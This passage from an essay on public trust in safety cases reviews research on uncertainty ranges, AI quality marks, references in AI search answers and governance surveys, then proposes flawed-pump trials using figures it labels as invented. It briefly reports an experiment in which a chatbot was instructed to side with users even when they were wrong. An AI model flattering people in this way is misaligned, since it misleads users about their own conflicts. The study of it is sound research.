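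The pump's owner is likely to lose less credibility by writing "We expect between 0.5 and 2 deaths a year per 100,000 users" than by writing "some uncertainty remains", and the range is more useful to a critic. But when Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the range in their second experiment, readers did not perceive the wider one as significantly more uncertain. A patient may therefore need a comparison, such as the range for manual injection, to tell whether the uncertainty is small or large.

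An average can also hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The BBC's readers already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and a company vouching for a product it profits from cannot count on the same goodwill. Readers may also react differently to a range of possible deaths than to a range of unemployment figures.

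### Certificates, references and warnings on AI

Research on AI has so far tested the small signals that ordinary users see, rather than their response to a full safety case.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing part of an inheritance through their bank. One group had an automated adviser with no quality mark, a second had one certified by a reliable agency, a third had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect the client's preferences, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. A proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate because it covers every possible input. The quality mark had almost no effect on trust, except on how well people felt they understood their adviser. When participants then learned that their investment had succeeded or failed, their trust changed substantially.

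The paper also reports a higher median investment with the proven adviser, but that result is best ignored. The paper gives medians of €50,000 and €65,000, although it says participants had only €10,000 to invest. The main finding is uncomfortable for anyone who commissions assurance, because people gave almost no credit for the best evidence and a great deal for a single outcome that could have been luck.

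Some signals raise trust, though not always for good reasons. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. People trusted answers with references more than answers without, and the increase was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented. The increase was larger among people with less education. Trust fell when the text was coloured to show the AI's confidence, whether that confidence was high or low.

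Most readers of a safety case will never open its many references. If the public responds to a safety case as these participants responded to search results, a thick document with a long bibliography will reassure people whether or not the evidence supports its claims.

Admitting a flaw lowers trust slightly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust by a *d* of between 0.11 and 0.18, but it did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise. A banner stating only that the chatbot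 was an AI had no detectable effect on anything measured.

Owners sometimes argue that a remaining risk is tolerable because they will warn users about it. The experiment gives reviewers a reason to doubt that argument, since users may believe a warning and trust the system a little less, but still follow its advice. An owner who relies on warnings should have to show that the warnings change users' behaviour.

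### Whom people want in charge

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so specialist knowledge does not seem to remove the doubt. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites the survey in arguing for independent certification.

People do not necessarily trust the state more than technology companies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in which Americans most trusted university researchers and the US military to develop AI, and trusted other parts of the government less than technology companies.

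People may answer differently when asked who should regulate AI rather than who should build it. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference for government over firms was about a quarter as large and came from four of the seven countries.

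| Country | Government or technology firms? | Safety or innovation? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Government | Safety, but not statistically significant |
| Germany, UK, US | Government | Safety, strongly |
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | Safety |
| India, South Africa | No significant preference | Safety, more modestly in India |

When the proposals concerned AI at work, people had no clear preference between governments and firms. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first, and most people who write and review safety cases come from that group. The survey offered only two kinds of authority, so it cannot show whether people would prefer a university team, a campaign group or a mixed panel to judge a safety case. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about rules, and someone may want the government to regulate AI without believing that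 its inspectors understand the technology.

### Publication, examination and change

The claim that publishing builds trust is therefore true at best as a weak average effect, and most of the evidence for it is about governments. The claim also lumps together three things that an owner can show the public.

| What the owner shows | What it tells a reader | Evidence on trust | How an owner could fake it |
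|---|---|---|---|
| The safety case | What the owner claims and why | A small rise on average; no change or a fall in several experiments | Length and impressive references |
| That critics examined it | Somebody else looked | Mixed: outside statements influenced people, but a certificate did not | A friendly reviewer, or a review of an early draft |
| What changed as a result | Whether the objections had any effect | Indirect | Trivial corrections |

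In de Fine Licht's experiment, an outside statement shaped people's beliefs more than the facts did, so a reviewer's signature on a safety case might reassure the public even if the reviewer had read nothing. QinetiQ signed the Nimrod safety case without reading it. The owner of a safety case should publish the reviewer's findings along with the reviewer's name, and should print answers beside the findings. Readers of the British radiation committee's two rival reports did not get such answers.

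*Does transparency generate legitimacy?* provides the closest evidence on whether showing the public what changed after scrutiny raises trust. It reports experiments about decisions in schools, in which people were more willing to accept how a decision had been made if they could see the reasoning. A careful explanation after a closed-door decision usually worked as well as full access to the discussion. Full access did better only when the discussion was respectful and rational. A log that gives reasons for accepting or overruling each objection provides that kind of careful explanation.

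Listing changes will not necessarily make an owner popular. With every change the owner admits an earlier mistake, and Slovic's theory predicts that readers will dwell on the mistake. An owner might also record only the objections it accepted, or leave a few easy errors for reviewers to find. A record of overruled objections is harder to fake, because the critics who made them can say whether the owner has described them fairly. METR gives readers a similar check on Anthropic by publishing its review of the original report beside its review of the revised one.

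### Measuring whether trust is well placed

An organiser can measure whether people trust safe systems more than unsafe ones. In a similar way, DemocracySpot's essay *Between too much and too little* roughly compares public trust in government with an index of government effectiveness across 135 countries. The two were consistent in 89 countries. In the other 46, people trusted a less effective government or distrusted a more effective one. The index is only a proxy for trustworthiness, but this method is better than ranking countries by trust alone.

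A safety case allows a sharper test because the organiser can create versions that differ in a known way. Suppose she prepares two versions of the pump's case. In one, the maker has tested the materials for allergic reactions. In the other, it has not, and the hazard log omits allergy. She shows each version to randomly chosen people, with different amounts of supporting material, and asks whether they would use the pump. The results below are invented.

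| What people see | Would use the sound pump | Would use the flawed pump | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's summary | 60% | 58% | 59% | 2 points |
| Summary and full case | 62% | 58% | 60% | 4 points |
| Summary and "independently reviewed" label | 75% | 73% | 74% | 2 points |
| Summary, reviewer's findings and owner's answers | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |

The label produces the highest average trust, so an organiser who wanted more trust would choose it. But people who see the label are no better at telling the pumps apart than those who see only the summary. The findings and answers produce the lowest average trust but are by far the most useful, because they steer most people away from the flawed pump while 70% still choose the sound one.

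The gap between trust in the sound pump and trust in the flawed one is not quite enough by itself, because one error may do more harm than the other. Suppose using the flawed pump is nine times as bad as refusing the sound one. For every 100 people offered each pump, the summary leads 40 to refuse the sound pump and 58 to use the flawed one, which gives a harm score of 40 + 9 × 58 = 562. The label scores 25 + 9 × 73 = 682, and the findings and answers score 30 + 9 × 30 = 300. The label has the same gap as the summary but does more harm, because it raises trust in both pumps equally and using the flawed pump is the worse error. If only one pump in ten on the market were flawed, the summary and the label would do equal harm, so the organiser needs some idea of how common such flaws are.

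Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each group to detect a difference of *d* = 0.15. At that size, the eight groups in the pump example would need 5,600 people, and showing that one gap is larger than another takes more people than comparing two averages. A smaller trial would still detect a gap of 40 points.

The same design would work for frontier AI. Two imaginary developers could issue identical summaries, even though one tested its model with the tools that staff will use and the other tested without them. If readers trust both developers equally, the summaries leave out a difference that matters.

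The wording of the questions affects the result. People answer "Do you trust this company?" from a general feeling, whereas "Would you expect this company to tell you about a failed test?" concerns a specific matter, as O'Neill and Bardrick recommend. Where possible, the organiser should watch what people do, since the chatbot users trusted the system less but still followed it. She should also report results separately for those who trusted the owner beforehand and those who didn't. The people surveyed should include journalists, nurses and staff of patients' associations, because most people will never read the case and will rely on these groups instead.

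The organiser of a trial with planted flaws should also check its results against real events. If regulators recall one of two pumps three years later, the organiser can see whether people had trusted that pump less. At the end of the trial, the organiser should tell all participants which version contained the flaw, since some of them may use a pump.
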